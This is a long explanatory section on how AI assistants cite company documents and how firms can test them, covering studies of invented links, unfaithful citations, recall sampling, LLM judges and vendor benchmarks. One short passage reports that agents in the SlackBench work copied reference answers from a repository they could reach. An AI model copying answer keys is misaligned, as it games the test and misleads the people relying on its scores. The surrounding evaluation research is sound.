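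Depending on the system, 5.4% to 18.5% of links failed, and 3.0% to 13.3% were invented. The invented share was lowest for Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search and highest for Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research. Together, the two deep research agents, which search in many steps and write long reports, invented 10.7% of their links, compared with 4.8% for the eight systems that searched more simply. But OpenAI's deep research agent invented only 3.5%. A real page that the archive never saved also counts as invented, so some of these rates may be too high.

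The team then tested three models on 2,177 expert-written questions. The share of failed links was 4.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 8.5% for GPT-5.1 and 9.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. More capable models have since replaced all three.

Checking the links removed nearly all the failures. Rao and colleagues gave the three models a tool that tests whether a link works, and had them use it to correct their answers to 435 of the questions. The share of failed links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude. For 10% to 20% of links, the tool could not determine whether the page existed, often because the site blocked automated visits. When the team opened a sample of these in a real browser, 89% led to a page that was either live or blocked. GPT-5 nano, a smaller model, kept returning links that the tool had already rejected.

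A workplace assistant can avoid this problem more simply, because its index already holds the address of every document. The model writes only a chunk's number, and software supplies the link. A working link still doesn't show that the page supports the claim.

### Citation support and citation faithfulness

Citation support concerns whether the cited passage says what the answer claims. Citation faithfulness concerns whether the model used that passage to produce the claim. Wallat and colleagues call a citation faithful only if it meets three conditions:

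- The search retrieved the document.
- The document supports the statement.
- The document had a causal effect on the statement.

Wallat and colleagues use the question "What is the capital of Germany?" to illustrate two ways a model can arrive at a citation. It may take the answer from a document that says "The capital of Germany is Berlin" and cite that document. Or it may answer from its training, then search for a document that agrees and cite the same one. The reader sees the same answer and citation either way. Wallat and colleagues call the second process post-rationalisation. It can also produce a wrong citation, for instance if the model picks a document about Berlin's nightlife because it contains the word "Berlin".

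| | The model used the amendment | The model did not use the amendment |
|---|---|---|
| The amendment sets the cap at 3% | Supported and faithful | Supported but unfaithful |
| The amendment does not mention a cap | The model misread it | The citation is simply wrong |

An entailment check compares the answer with the passage, so it can show whether the passage supports the answer (the table's rows) but not whether the model used the passage (the columns). To find out what a model used, researchers have to change the documents and see whether its answer or its citations change.

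### Planting words in the wrong document

Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to answer from documents. They took short phrases, usually two to four tokens long, from its cited answers, added them to other documents and asked the same questions again. A phrase like "Emperor penguin" at the end of an unrelated page is not evidence, so the model should not cite that page.

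The model cited the altered document in 12% of cases when it was a random one, 57% when it was relevant but previously uncited, and 55% when the model had already cited it for something else. A few words can easily lead the model to cite a document, but the test was designed to cause this error, so these rates don't measure how many ordinary citations are unfaithful.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the experiment but also ran the same documents without the planted words, a comparison the original lacked. This matters most for documents the model had already cited. The model may cite them again even without the planted words, so counting every repeat as an effect of those words would make them look far more powerful than they are.

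Researchers added words to passages that Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, had not cited. The model then cited the altered passage for 9% to 15% of claims on three sets of questions about Wikipedia, and for 3% on questions about other web text. In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker in a Batman film and cited an article about him. After the researchers added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited that summary.

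Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that other teams had trained from the same model by rewarding correct answers. The agents were about as easy to mislead as the original model. The test would probably have missed differences smaller than seven percentage points, but given its results, a large improvement from this kind of training is unlikely.

### Replacing a fact and asking again

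Planted words can move a citation even when the answer itself came from the right document. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, tested the source of the answer more directly. Their method has four steps:

1. Ask a question and find a number, usually a year, that appears in both the answer and the retrieved passages.
2. Replace the number with a false one everywhere in the passages, including their titles.
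3. Ask the same question again.
4. If the model gives the false number, it used the passages. If it repeats the original, it answered from memory.

In one test, a model was given passages altered to date the film *Smokey and the Bandit* to 1952. It answered 1977, the correct year, but cited three of the altered passages, which did not support that answer. In another test, the passages dated the first iPhone to 1967, and the model repeated that year, giving an answer that was false but faithful to the passages.

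| Model | Parameters | Answers from memory |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.5 billion | 1.2% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.5 billion | 6.5% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 3 billion | 8.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.6 billion | 8.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 14.8 billion | 13.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8 billion | 15.7% |

The four largest models cited a source in 89% to 100% of the answers they gave from memory, so a citation did not mean that an answer came from the documents.

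The rates depend on how implausible the false number is. The table uses changes of 18 to 40 years. With changes of two to five years, the rate fell to 4.6% for Qwen2.5-7B and 8.5% for Qwen2.5-14B. The lower figures are probably better estimates, because a model that does not date the iPhone to 1967 may have sensibly rejected the passage's date rather than ignored the passage. In about a quarter of cases, Qwen2.5-14B gave the false number but added a warning that the source looked wrong. Abbas and colleagues counted an answer as based on the passages whenever it asserted the false number, even with such a warning. They discarded the 19% to 24% of cases in which the model gave neither number.

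They also tested whether entailment checks could detect which answers came from memory. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the main checker scored between 0.45 and 0.55 on the six models. Three other checkers did not do meaningfully better.

Abbas and colleagues explain this by saying that a model answering from memory picks a passage that agrees with its answer. That is a good explanation for ordinary use, where the passage is correct and a support check should approve the citation, but not for this test, where the altered passages contradicted the remembered numbers. With Qwen2.5-7B, the cited passage contained the answer's number for none of the 35 answers from memory, compared with 96.5% of the cited answers that used the passages. A simple search for the number would have separated nearly all of them. The test therefore also shows that entailment models can overlook a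 wrong number, so an assistant should compare numbers separately.

The best signal compared the model's predictions for the number with and without the passages. It scored 0.79 on average, but at best only 45% of the answers it flagged had come from memory, so most of its warnings would have been false alarms.

### Why private facts may behave differently

All six models were small and open, with at most 15 billion parameters, and the questions were about public facts from Wikipedia. The rate rose with size in the Qwen family, but nobody has used this method on the much larger models behind most commercial assistants. Qwen2.5-14B's output included objections to false dates, which also suggests that larger models may respond differently to altered text.

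A model can't recall a supplier contract that it wasn't trained on. Abbas and colleagues separated the facts that Qwen2.5-7B could produce without any passages from those it could not. The model answered from memory for 13.2% of the first group and 2.9% of the second. The rate for private facts should be closer to the lower figure, or below it, since the model may have learned some facts in the second group but failed to produce them when asked.

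However, a model may guess a contract's terms from what contracts usually contain. If payment terms are often 30 days, it may write "30 days" even though this contract specifies 45. A support check works better here than for public facts, because the guess will usually conflict with the document. Only a guess that happens to be right would pass unnoticed. Some company facts are also public, such as directors' names or figures from an annual report, and a model may reproduce an outdated version of them.

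In a private collection, the model may take the 3% cap from a spreadsheet but cite the amendment because it looks more official. These experiments did not measure this form of unfaithful citation. To test for it, a company can change the cap in a copy of only one of the two documents and ask again.

### How a model decides to cite

van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked inside Llama-3.1-8B to see what triggers a citation. They asked it simple questions, such as what the capital of Uganda is, once with a document that contained the answer and once with an irrelevant one. They then copied parts of the model's internal state from one run into the other, and measured whether it became more likely to start a citation or to end the sentence.

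The model relied heavily on matching names. Its early layers marked "Uganda" in the question as a name that also appeared in the document, and later layers used that mark to decide whether to cite. The model's internal state at the point where it wrote the answer was not among the strongest influences on that decision, although one would expect it to be if the citation depended on how the model found the answer.

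The citations could also change while the answers stayed mostly the same. Strengthening the relevant parts of the model by 20% restored more than 90% of missing citations with almost no effect on the answers. Weakening another set of parts removed nine of 13 unwanted citations. On harder questions that needed several documents, strengthening raised the share of answers citing exactly the right documents only from 0.1% to 2.4%.

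Van Dort and Heuss studied one small model and did not trace how it produced its answers, so they can't rule out that answering and citing share some steps. If other models also match names, contracts would be difficult for them, because every draft, amendment and email about a supplier contains the same name.

### Does faithfulness matter if the reader can check?

An employee who opens Amendment 2 and reads that the cap is 3% has what she needs. The clause binds the supplier whether the model took the figure from the document, recalled it or guessed it. Lawyers do something similar when they remember a rule and then look up the statute to cite. On this view, a company should concentrate on support (whether the source backs the answer), which it can check, rather than faithfulness (whether the model used the source), which nobody can yet detect reliably in a single answer.

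The argument assumes she opens the amendment. Van Dort and Heuss point out that citations matter most to people who can't easily judge the sources, and that even misleading explanations can increase trust. Someone who reads 40 answers a day will check a few and rely on the rest because they have links.

Checking one passage also doesn't show which other passages the model left out. If it generates the 5% figure first and then searches for a passage that supports it, it may cite the original contract and omit the amendment, and opening the link would falsely reassure the employee. A model that answers from memory may keep giving an old figure after the document has changed. If an answer is wrong, the people fixing the assistant need to know which document caused the error.

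If someone will verify a single fact, it is enough for the citation to lead to the current, authoritative document that supports it. Faithfulness, meaning that the model actually based its answer on the cited document, matters more when nobody will check the answer or when another program acts on it. Even then, most companies should first fix unsupported claims and citations to the wrong version of a document. Those errors are easier to find, and the model is less likely to answer from memory when the facts are private.

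### Distinguishing quotation from inference

A link doesn't show how the source supports the claim. *GenProve* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to cite specific source sentences and label how it used each one. A quotation copies the source or stays close to its wording, a compression shortens it, and an inference states something that follows from it. If the amendment sets a cap of 3%, then "the cap is 3%" is close to a quotation, while "the supplier can charge at most €6,000 more" is an inference that also depends on the annual spending.

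GPT-4o labelled existing answers for the training and test data, and people checked and corrected the labels. A citation counted as correct only if the document, the sentence and the label all matched the reference. The table gives the citations' F1 score, which combines precision and recall, out of 100, and an LLM judge's scores for each label from 0 to 5.

| Model | F1 | Quotation | Compression | Inference |
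|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 17.9 | 2.39 | 1.97 | 0.29 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 42.9 | 4.33 | 1.09 | 0.19 |
| GLM-4.5 | 44.6 | 4.13 | 0.91 | 0.79 |
| GenProve | 51.2 | 4.43 | 2.45 | 1.40 |

The other 14 models that Wei and colleagues tested all scored below 1 on inference. Some of the low scores come from disagreements over labels, because the judge penalised a model that found the right evidence but called an inference a compression. GenProve also had an advantage because it was trained on the same kind of data. Even so, its score of 1.40 is too low for an assistant to rely on the model to label its own inferences.

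Software can catch many calculations and inferences with a simple rule. If a sentence in the answer contains a number, date or name that appears in none of the answer's quotations, the assistant marks that sentence as a calculation or inference. Sentences that give a cause or combine several documents need a separate check, because they may be inferences even if every word in them comes from the sources.

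### A procedure for a usable citation

The assistant should build each citation from the index, and leave the model as little to fill in as possible:

1. Have the model copy the relevant passage with its chunk number.
2. Check the copy against the stored text, with an exact match for numbers, dates, names and negations.
3. Take the document's identifier, version, date and status from the index, because a model may invent them.
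4. If the passage only repeats another document, find and cite the original. If the original is missing, say so, as in "according to the minutes of 12 May".
5. Write one claim per sentence where possible, and put each citation directly after the claim it supports.
6. Check that the cited passages, taken together, support the claim.
7. Mark any inference or calculation, and cite every source it depends on.

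For the price cap, the result might look like this:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | The price cap in Contract 1182 for 2027 is 3% |
| Exact passage | "the Supplier may raise prices by no more than 3%" |
| Document | Contract 1182, Amendment 2, clause 7 |
| Version | Final version, replaces the 5% cap in the original contract |
| Date | Signed 4 March 2025 |
| Status | Signed and in force |
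| Type of support | Quotation |

The quoted passage should be short but complete enough to check. *Concise and Sufficient Sub-Sentence Citations for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) warns that cited text often leaves out what a sentence is about. "No more than 3%" could refer to prices, late fees or defective goods, so the quotation has to include the words "raise prices". If the next sentence gives an exception, the quotation should include that too.

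The answer itself needs only a short label, such as "Amendment 2, signed 4 March 2025", with the other details one click away. The link should open the version of the document that the assistant read, at the highlighted passage, because someone may have changed or removed that passage in the latest version.

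## Testing an assistant on a company's own questions

Published benchmark scores are a poor guide to how an assistant will do on one company's documents, because they depend so heavily on the collection, the questions and the harness. To learn how often its own assistant misses contracts or cites drafts, a company has to test it on its own questions. The work goes in this order:

1. Collect questions that employees have really asked.
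2. Sort them by type.
3. Write each answer as a list of separate facts.
4. Mark the documents that contain those facts.
5. Run the assistant and save what each stage passes on.
6. Score each stage.
7. Trace each failure to the stage that caused it.

Most of the effort goes into the first four steps, but the company can reuse the results whenever it changes the model, the parser or the search.

### Collecting and sorting the questions

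Real questions can come from the old search engine's log, requests to the legal department and chat help channels. The test should keep them as people typed them, because an assistant that handles "What is the maximum price increase under Contract 1182 in 2027?" may fail on "heron price rise next yr?".

A language model can write hundreds of test questions in minutes, but they may be much easier than real ones. *WixQA* (Cohen, Burg and colleagues, 2025) presents three sets of questions about the same 6,221 help articles from Wix, which sells software for building websites. The first set has 200 real customer questions with answers by support experts. For the second, a model condensed customers' conversations with a support chatbot into 200 short questions and answers, which experts checked. For the third, GPT-4o wrote one question from each article.

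An LLM judge gave the scores in the table, on a scale from 0 to 1. "Evidence found" measures how much of the reference answer's essential information appeared in the top five articles. The answer score measures how much of that information appeared in the answers, and its range covers four language models and both search methods.

| Question set | Need several articles | Evidence found, keyword | Evidence found, vector | Answer score |
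|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real customer questions | 27% | 0.72–0.73 | 0.81 | 0.72–0.85 |
| From chatbot conversations | 14% | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.63–0.77 |
| Generated from articles | 0% | 0.95–0.96 | 0.96–0.97 | 0.83–0.87 |

Vector search was clearly better than keyword search on the real questions, but a company that tested only with generated questions would conclude that the two methods were equally good and that its search was almost perfect. The language models' scores also differed less on the generated questions. With keyword search, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 0.72 and GPT-4o 0.83 on the real questions, but 0.85 and 0.86 on the generated ones.

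One reason is that each generated question needs only one article. GPT-4o also had that article in its prompt when it wrote the question, so the two probably share wording. But the number of articles can't explain everything. The questions from chatbot conversations were the hardest, even though fewer of them needed several articles than the real questions did. They were also the shortest, with a median of 12 tokens, which gave the search less text to match.

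Generated questions are still useful for covering types of question that employees rarely ask. In *Generating Q&A Benchmarks for RAG Evaluation in Enterprise Settings*, Filice, Horowitz and colleagues describe a tool that lets a company choose the types of question and the share of each. The company should report results on generated and real questions separately.

Sorting test questions by type matters because the average score depends on the mix of questions. Suppose an assistant gets 85% of simple lookups and 40% of list questions right. Its average is 76% if a fifth of the test questions ask for lists, and 62.5% if half of them do. Questions that ask for totals, questions about the latest version and questions that the documents don't answer should also have their own scores.

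The test questions and answers have to stay outside the collection the assistant searches. While developing SlackBench, Li and colleagues gave agents an access key that also opened the repository containing the benchmark's reference answers, and in a few cases agents copied them. In a company, saving an answer sheet in an indexed folder would likewise give the assistant access to the answers.

### Writing the answers and marking the documents

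A subject expert writes each reference answer as a list of separate facts, so that a grader can mark them one at a time. The answer to the supplier question has twelve entries, each with a contract, a cap and a source. For some types of question, Sun and colleagues also list statements that a right answer must not contain, to catch errors caused by similar documents. For Contract 1182, one such statement could be "The cap for 2027 is 5%".

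Reference answers need checking too. At Wix, three other experts reviewed each answer to a real question, and two senior experts then checked the whole set. For the questions from chatbot conversations, people followed the instructions in each answer to see whether they solved the problem. A company with fewer experts can have two people compile the hardest lists separately and compare them.

The next step is to mark the documents that contain the facts, and preferably the exact passages. Brabant (2026), in *Evaluating RAG Metrics in Applied Contexts*, compared scores based on documents and on marked words at the telecom company Orange, using 96 questions about 479 business documents. Counting a document as found when the search returned any part of it gave a score with almost no correlation to people's ratings of the answers (0.05, where 1 is perfect). The share of the marked words that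 the search returned did better, at 0.35. Scoring by document can count a forty-page contract as found when the search has returned only the page with the parties' addresses.

With the facts and documents marked, the company can calculate five measures:

| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Recall at k | The share of the needed documents that appear in the first k results |
| Fact completeness | The share of the listed facts that the answer contains |
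| Correctness | Whether the answer agrees with the reference answer and contradicts none of it |
| Citation support | The share of cited claims that the cited passages support |
| Abstention accuracy | The share of unanswerable questions that the assistant declines for the right reason |

Abstention accuracy needs a separate count of needless refusals beside it.

Two assistants can rank differently on completeness and correctness. On EnterpriseRAG-Bench, the agent with shell tools supplied 61.1% of the expected facts, compared with 56.0% for keyword search, but keyword search produced more correct answers. Sun and colleagues combine the two measures in their leaderboard by giving each correct answer its completeness score and each incorrect answer zero.

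Under that rule, the assistant's answer to the supplier question would probably score zero, because its 5% cap contradicts the reference. If the assistant had left that contract out, the answer would have the same eight correct caps and might score 67%. The rule penalises errors more than omissions, which suits questions where a wrong figure does more harm than a missing one. For a list that people will treat as complete, reporting the two measures separately is better.

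### Scoring the supplier question

| What the grader counts | Result | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts found | 9 of 12 | 75% |
| Contracts with the right cap | 8 of 12 | 67% |
| Contracts with the right cap and a valid source | 7 of 12 | 58% |
| Citations that contain the claim made | 9 of 9 | 100% |

A support check measures only the last row. It passes the 5% cap because the original contract contains that figure, and it passes the unsigned draft because the draft contains the right cap. The three missing contracts have no citations to check. The assistant could list a single contract, quote it accurately and still score 100%. A company that tracked only citation support would give a perfect score to an answer that got five of the twelve contracts wrong in some way.

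Brabant's results support the same conclusion. Four ready-made measures that compare an answer with the retrieved text correlated only weakly with people's ratings. This is unsurprising, because the measures don't use the reference answer and so can't detect when the search has missed a fact.

The denominator also needs to be stated, because dividing by the nine contracts listed instead of the twelve that exist would raise 67% to 89% and 58% to 78%.

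### Tracing each error to its stage

To find out what to repair, someone has to follow each error through the saved record of the run. For the supplier question, the record might show this:

| Error | What the record shows | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| First contract missing | The index contains no text for it | Run OCR on the scan |
| Second contract missing | It ranked 140th, and the search returned 100 results | Add "indexation" to the query |
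| Third contract missing | The search returned it, but the reranker dropped it | Pass more results to the model |
| 5% instead of 3% | The contract and its amendment were both in the prompt | Extract each cap with its date, then apply the amendment |
| Unsigned draft cited | The draft and the signed contract were both in the prompt | Take each document's status from the index |

When the record is unclear, the tester can put the needed documents directly in the prompt and ask again. If the answer is now right, the fault is probably in the search or reranking. If it is still wrong, better search alone won't fix it. At first, people should do this tracing instead of an automatic classifier, because the one Leung and colleagues tested often disagreed with annotators about which stage was responsible.

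### Why the list of needed documents is uncertain

Nobody can read 40,000 documents for every test question, so the list of documents needed for an answer includes only those that the people who made it knew about or found. If the list has twelve contracts and the assistant finds a thirteenth that the legal department had forgotten, automatic scoring counts it as an error.

For this reason, Sun and colleagues treat their labels as "revisable hypotheses." They ran keyword search, vector search and an agent on every question and pooled the results with the documents already marked. Three LLM judges then classified each document as required, valid (relevant but unnecessary) or invalid. The researchers added a new document to the list only if a majority of judges called it required, and kept a marked document unless a majority called it invalid. Returning valid documents, such as a second one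 that states the same fact, doesn't lower an assistant's score.

The team had written more questions than it needed, so it discarded those whose labels had changed before releasing the benchmark. The remaining labels are more reliable, but the questions may be tidier than a company's own, which several documents often answer. The leaderboard keeps the original labels so that old and new scores remain comparable, and corrections go into later versions.

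A company can pool the documents found by its old search engine, its new assistant and a colleague who knows the files. Someone should review each unexpected document before counting it as an error. If the review changes which documents are labelled relevant, every version of the assistant needs a new score.

### Estimating what every search missed

Pooling can't reveal a relevant document that none of the searches returned. To estimate how many were missed, someone has to read a random sample of the remaining documents. Suppose a search for documents about supplier disputes returns 400 of the company's 40,000 documents, and reviewers judge 300 of them relevant. They then read a random sample of 1,500 of the other 39,600 and find 3 more relevant documents.

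Estimated relevant documents missed = 39,600 × 3 / 1,500 = 79

Estimated recall = 300 / (300 + 79) = 79%

Another sample might have contained one or six relevant documents instead of three. With 95% confidence, between about 0.04% and 0.58% of the remaining documents are relevant, which means 16 to 231 missed documents and a recall between roughly 56% and 95%.

Webber (2012), in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, warns that the single figure is risky because a small sample may contain no relevant documents, which makes recall look perfect when it may not be. People who test their own search also have an incentive to keep the sample small. If the reviewers had found no relevant documents in their 1,500, the estimate would be 100%, but recall could still be as low as 76%. If they had found 12 in a sample of 6,000, the estimate would again be 79%, with a narrower range of about 68% to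 88%.

Finding even a few relevant documents in a sample of what a search left out can mean that the search missed many. In a US lawsuit described on FindLaw, one side sampled 2,397 of the 590,706 documents that its searches had left out and found two relevant ones. At that rate, about 490 of the 590,706 would be relevant.

Random sampling doesn't suit a question that only a few documents can answer. If only three supplier contracts are missing, a random sample of 1,500 documents has about an 11% chance of including any of them. Sampling where the missing documents are likely to be works better. If the archive holds 600 contracts that the assistant didn't list, including the three missing ones, reading a random half of the 600 has about an 88% chance of finding at least one.

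Sampling only what the search left out can also overstate recall. In legal document reviews, software often picks documents for reviewers to label and leaves the rest unopened. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* gives an invented example in which a sample of the unopened documents suggests a recall of 76%. When the sample also covers the labelled documents, the estimate drops to 37%, mainly because the reviewers had rejected many relevant documents.

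In June 2026, the law firm Redgrave found a gap of this kind in a review of 45,004 documents. Cameron's *Gen AI TAR* also describes the review. According to ACEDS, the software reported 100% recall based on a sample of the documents it had discarded. An expert checked a random sample from the whole collection blind and estimated recall at 64%. A workplace assistant can miss a contract in the same way if the search returns it but the reranker or the model leaves it out. The test sample should therefore include documents that the search returned but the answer didn't use.

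### Lawyers who thought they had found most of the evidence

People who use a search tool can be badly wrong about how much it finds. Blair and Maron (1985), in *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System*, studied searches of just under 40,000 documents (about 350,000 pages) that lawyers were using to defend a large corporate lawsuit. Two lawyers wrote 51 requests for information, and two paralegals turned them into queries for STAIRS, an IBM system that matched words and combinations of words. The lawyers said they needed at least 75% of the relevant documents. They read the results and asked for more searches until they stated in writing that they were satisfied.

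Blair and Maron looked for relevant documents the searches had missed by drawing random samples from parts of the collection that they expected to be rich in them. The lawyers judged these documents without knowing whether they came from a sample or their own searches. Over the 40 requests used for the results, 79% of the retrieved documents were relevant, but the searches had found only 20% of the relevant documents on average. The share found may be lower still, because the samples covered only part of the collection.

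The main cause was variation in wording. The lawyers wanted everything about an accident, but people involved in it had written of an "unfortunate situation" or a "difficulty", and the minutes of one meeting began "We all know why we're here". A device called "trap correction" also appeared in documents as "wire warp", "shunt correction system", "Roman circle method" and "air truck". Blair and Maron spent more than 40 hours tracing these names and stopped only because they ran out of time.

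Vector search and query rewriting can handle some of these differences, so 20% is not a forecast of a current assistant's recall. But the reason for the lawyers' overconfidence still applies. Most of the documents they saw were relevant, and they could not see the relevant ones that the search had missed. An employee reading a list of nine contracts is in the same position, so user satisfaction is weak evidence of recall. The study took six months and cost almost half a million dollars, which helps explain why such measurements are rare.

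### Using a language model as the judge

People take a long time to read every answer, so most tests use an LLM judge to compare answers with reference answers. The older method of counting shared words can be misleading. On Wix's real questions with keyword search, Gemini 2.0 Flash had the highest word overlap with the reference answers but the lowest factual score, and the reverse was true of GPT-4o. However, GPT-4o was also the judge, which may have raised its factual score.

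Judge models can be reliable when the answers are short. Li and colleagues reviewed all 264 judgments that GPT-5.4 made about one agent's answers on SlackBench and agreed with 95.8% of them. Judge models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also agreed with each other more than 95% of the time. Most of these answers were either right or wrong, and the judge had a reference answer or checklist to compare them with.

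Automatic scores agree less closely with people's judgments on long answers and on matters of degree. *RAGChecker* (2024) compared automatic scores with people's preferences between 280 pairs of answers. The correlation was 0.62 for overall quality and 0.50 for correctness. The annotators' judgments correlated with each other at only 0.70 and 0.64, so part of the gap comes from disagreement between people. *RAGXplain* (2025) cites an earlier test in which agreement with people was 0.95 on whether the retrieved text supports an answer, but 0.70 on whether that text is relevant.

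A judge can agree with people on most answers and still pass many of the wrong ones. Suppose 85% of an assistant's answers are right, and the judge passes all of those and a fifth of the wrong ones. It agrees with people 97% of the time, but it reports 88% accuracy. People should therefore check the judge on a set with plenty of wrong answers and count how many of those it passes.

The order of the answers, their format and the model that wrote them can also bias a judge. To reduce this, Sun and colleagues randomly swap the order when comparing two systems and remove citations before grading. Desai and Rahmfeld (2026), in *Benchmarking agentic RAG on workplace questions*, report that GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus each favoured its own answers when comparing Onyx's assistant with its rivals, but their figures only partly support this. Against ChatGPT, Onyx won 59.2% of comparisons with GPT-5.2 as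 the judge and 68.7% with Claude, but both products used GPT-5.2 to write their answers. Against Claude, the two judges gave Onyx nearly the same win rate.

Brabant also warns that a measure could match people's ratings just by detecting which questions are hard. Such a measure would give every assistant the same score. To rule this out, the company can have people and the judge grade two versions of the assistant on the same questions, and check whether they prefer the same version.

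### How many questions a test needs

If an assistant answers 170 of 200 questions correctly, its score is 85%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 79% to 89%. The interval assumes that the 200 questions are a random sample of what employees ask. If the assistant answers 17 of 20 questions of one type correctly, its score for that type is also 85%, but the interval is 64% to 95%. Scores for small groups of questions can therefore show a very large drop in accuracy but not a modest improvement.

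The company should compare two versions of the assistant by running both on the same questions and looking at those where the results differ. Suppose the new version gets 178 of 200 right instead of 170. If it fixed 14 answers and broke 6, chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 12% of the time. If it fixed 9 and broke 1, the figure would be only about 2%, so the same eight-question gain would be much stronger evidence of improvement.

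Answers can also change from one run to the next. Li and colleagues ran each agent three times and averaged the results. Repetition shows how much an assistant's answers vary, but it doesn't replace a wider range of questions. A larger test doesn't remove the judge's errors either, because a judge that misses a fifth of wrong answers will still miss a fifth of them in a test of 2,000 questions.

### Reading a vendor's test

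Desai and Rahmfeld's comparison, published in February 2026, is a good example to practise on because they disclosed so much about it. They compared Onyx's assistant with ChatGPT Enterprise, Claude Enterprise and Notion AI on questions about the web and roughly 220,000 of Onyx's own documents. LLM judges preferred Onyx to ChatGPT 64.0% of the time, to Claude 68.1% and to Notion 73.9%, counting ties as half a win. The first two comparisons used 99 questions and the third used 74.

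Onyx wrote the questions, chose the documents and set the grading rules, and Desai and Rahmfeld acknowledge the conflict of interest. They hid the vendors' names from the judges, randomised the order of the answers and used four grading methods with two judge models. They also published the grading instructions and, with some redactions, the questions, but outsiders can't repeat the test because the documents are private.

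A buyer should first ask what the headline number measures. A win rate shows how often judges preferred one answer to another, and both answers could be wrong. One of the four methods assumed that facts shared by several answers were probably right, so an error shared by several products could count in their favour. The 64.0% win rate is based on 99 questions, which gives it a margin of error of about nine points either way.

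Only 50 of the 99 questions depended on internal documents alone. Onyx won 65.5% of its comparisons with ChatGPT on those questions and 72.6% on questions about public knowledge, so the win rate is weak evidence that Onyx searches company documents better. Desai and Rahmfeld point instead to average scores, where Onyx led ChatGPT by 16% on internal questions and 10% on public ones. Onyx did worse than both ChatGPT and Claude on five deliberately vague questions, such as "What did we decide?", because it tended to answer them anyway.

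The test didn't cover some of the errors that matter most for supplier contracts. Desai and Rahmfeld removed the citations before grading, didn't score the search separately, and gave faithfulness to the sources only 5% of the weight. An answer that cited an unsigned draft would have lost few or no points. The buyer should also check which versions the vendor tested. In this test, the rivals ran on GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, which newer models have since replaced.

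Other vendors have published tests that their own products won. Writer's product came first of eight in its test, and CustomGPT published *CustomGPT Beats OpenAI in RAG Benchmark*. A vendor is unlikely to publish a test that it lost, so these wins are weak evidence of which product is best. A buyer learns more by running every candidate on the same documents, with the same permissions and with questions that no vendor has seen.

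Confidentiality may prevent a company from testing an assistant on its own documents before buying it. LightOn's *EDiTh* (2026) describes a substitute, a collection of more than 1,000 documents from a fictional French industrial group, with questions whose answers are known. One question is which supplier contracts cover a force majeure event. German contracts call this "Höhere Gewalt", and some English ones call it "Excusable Delays". LightOn sells search software, and any vendor can tune its product to a public test, so a good result justifies a trial on the company's own files but doesn't replace it.

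## Running the assistant: checks on each answer, human review and monitoring

Once the assistant is in use, employees ask questions that have no reference answer. The company can still compare each answer with the documents it was based on and decide which answers a person should review.

### Checking a finished answer

A checker is software that examines an answer before the employee sees it. It first splits the answer into claims, because one sentence can contain both a right claim and a wrong one. *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) describes a method that compares each claim with one chunk of the retrieved text at a time, then with all the chunks together. The second comparison matters when an amendment in one chunk replaces a clause in another.

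Splitting an answer into separate claims can change their meaning, for example if "The cap is 3%, excluding energy costs" becomes "The cap is 3%". *CompareDR* (2026), a benchmark for AI research reports, therefore instructs its checker to keep every condition, date and qualification. It also gives the checker five possible verdicts, which would suit a workplace assistant too.

| Verdict | Example | What the assistant can do |
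|---|---|---|
| Supported | The answer and the amendment both give 3% | Keep the claim |
| Partly supported | The source gives the cap but doesn't mention energy costs | Search for the missing part or remove it |
| Contradicted | The answer gives 5% and the cited amendment gives 3% | Correct the claim and check it again |
| Not enough material | The cited file did not open | Tell the employee that the claim is unchecked |
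| Not cited | The claim has no source | Find a source or remove the claim |

Ordinary software can do some of the checking by repeating every calculation and looking for each number and date in the cited passage. *Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026) reports that 10% to 20% of the claims in AI-written investment reports could not be verified from their citations. One report gave February 2024 as the end of an investigation into Amazon, but the cited page gave 3 November. Software that compared the dates would have caught the error.

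Software can also check the index for the status of each cited document. If the index links the amendment to the original contract, this would reveal that the 5% cap in Contract 1182 is outdated, which a support check misses.

### How many errors checkers catch

*Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) tested whether AI can find false citations in legal documents. Its dataset has 1,000 excerpts from real court briefs, half of them with inserted errors such as a nonexistent case or an altered quotation, and 300 statements by language models about what a case had decided. The table gives results for the 390 items kept for testing.

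| Checker | Errors caught | Flags that were right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, no search | 58.2% | 36.9% |
| GPT-5, with search tools | 84.4% | 40.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with search tools | 66.9% | 16.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code | 62.8% | 76.1% |

Newer models have since replaced all of these, but teams still have to choose between catching more errors and raising fewer false alarms. GPT-5 would suit a team that reviews every flag, while Claude Code would annoy employees less if they saw its warnings directly.

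Some false alarms came from gaps in the reference material. The test included 132 genuine citations that a lookup in CourtListener, a free database of court opinions, did not find. Gemini flagged 65.9% of them as false and GPT-5 flagged 25.0%. A company's checker could make the same mistake with a contract that is missing from the index, so it needs a separate verdict for sources it can't find. With search tools, GPT-5 caught 95.2% of altered quotations but only 52.8% of wrong page references, partly because free databases often lack page numbers.

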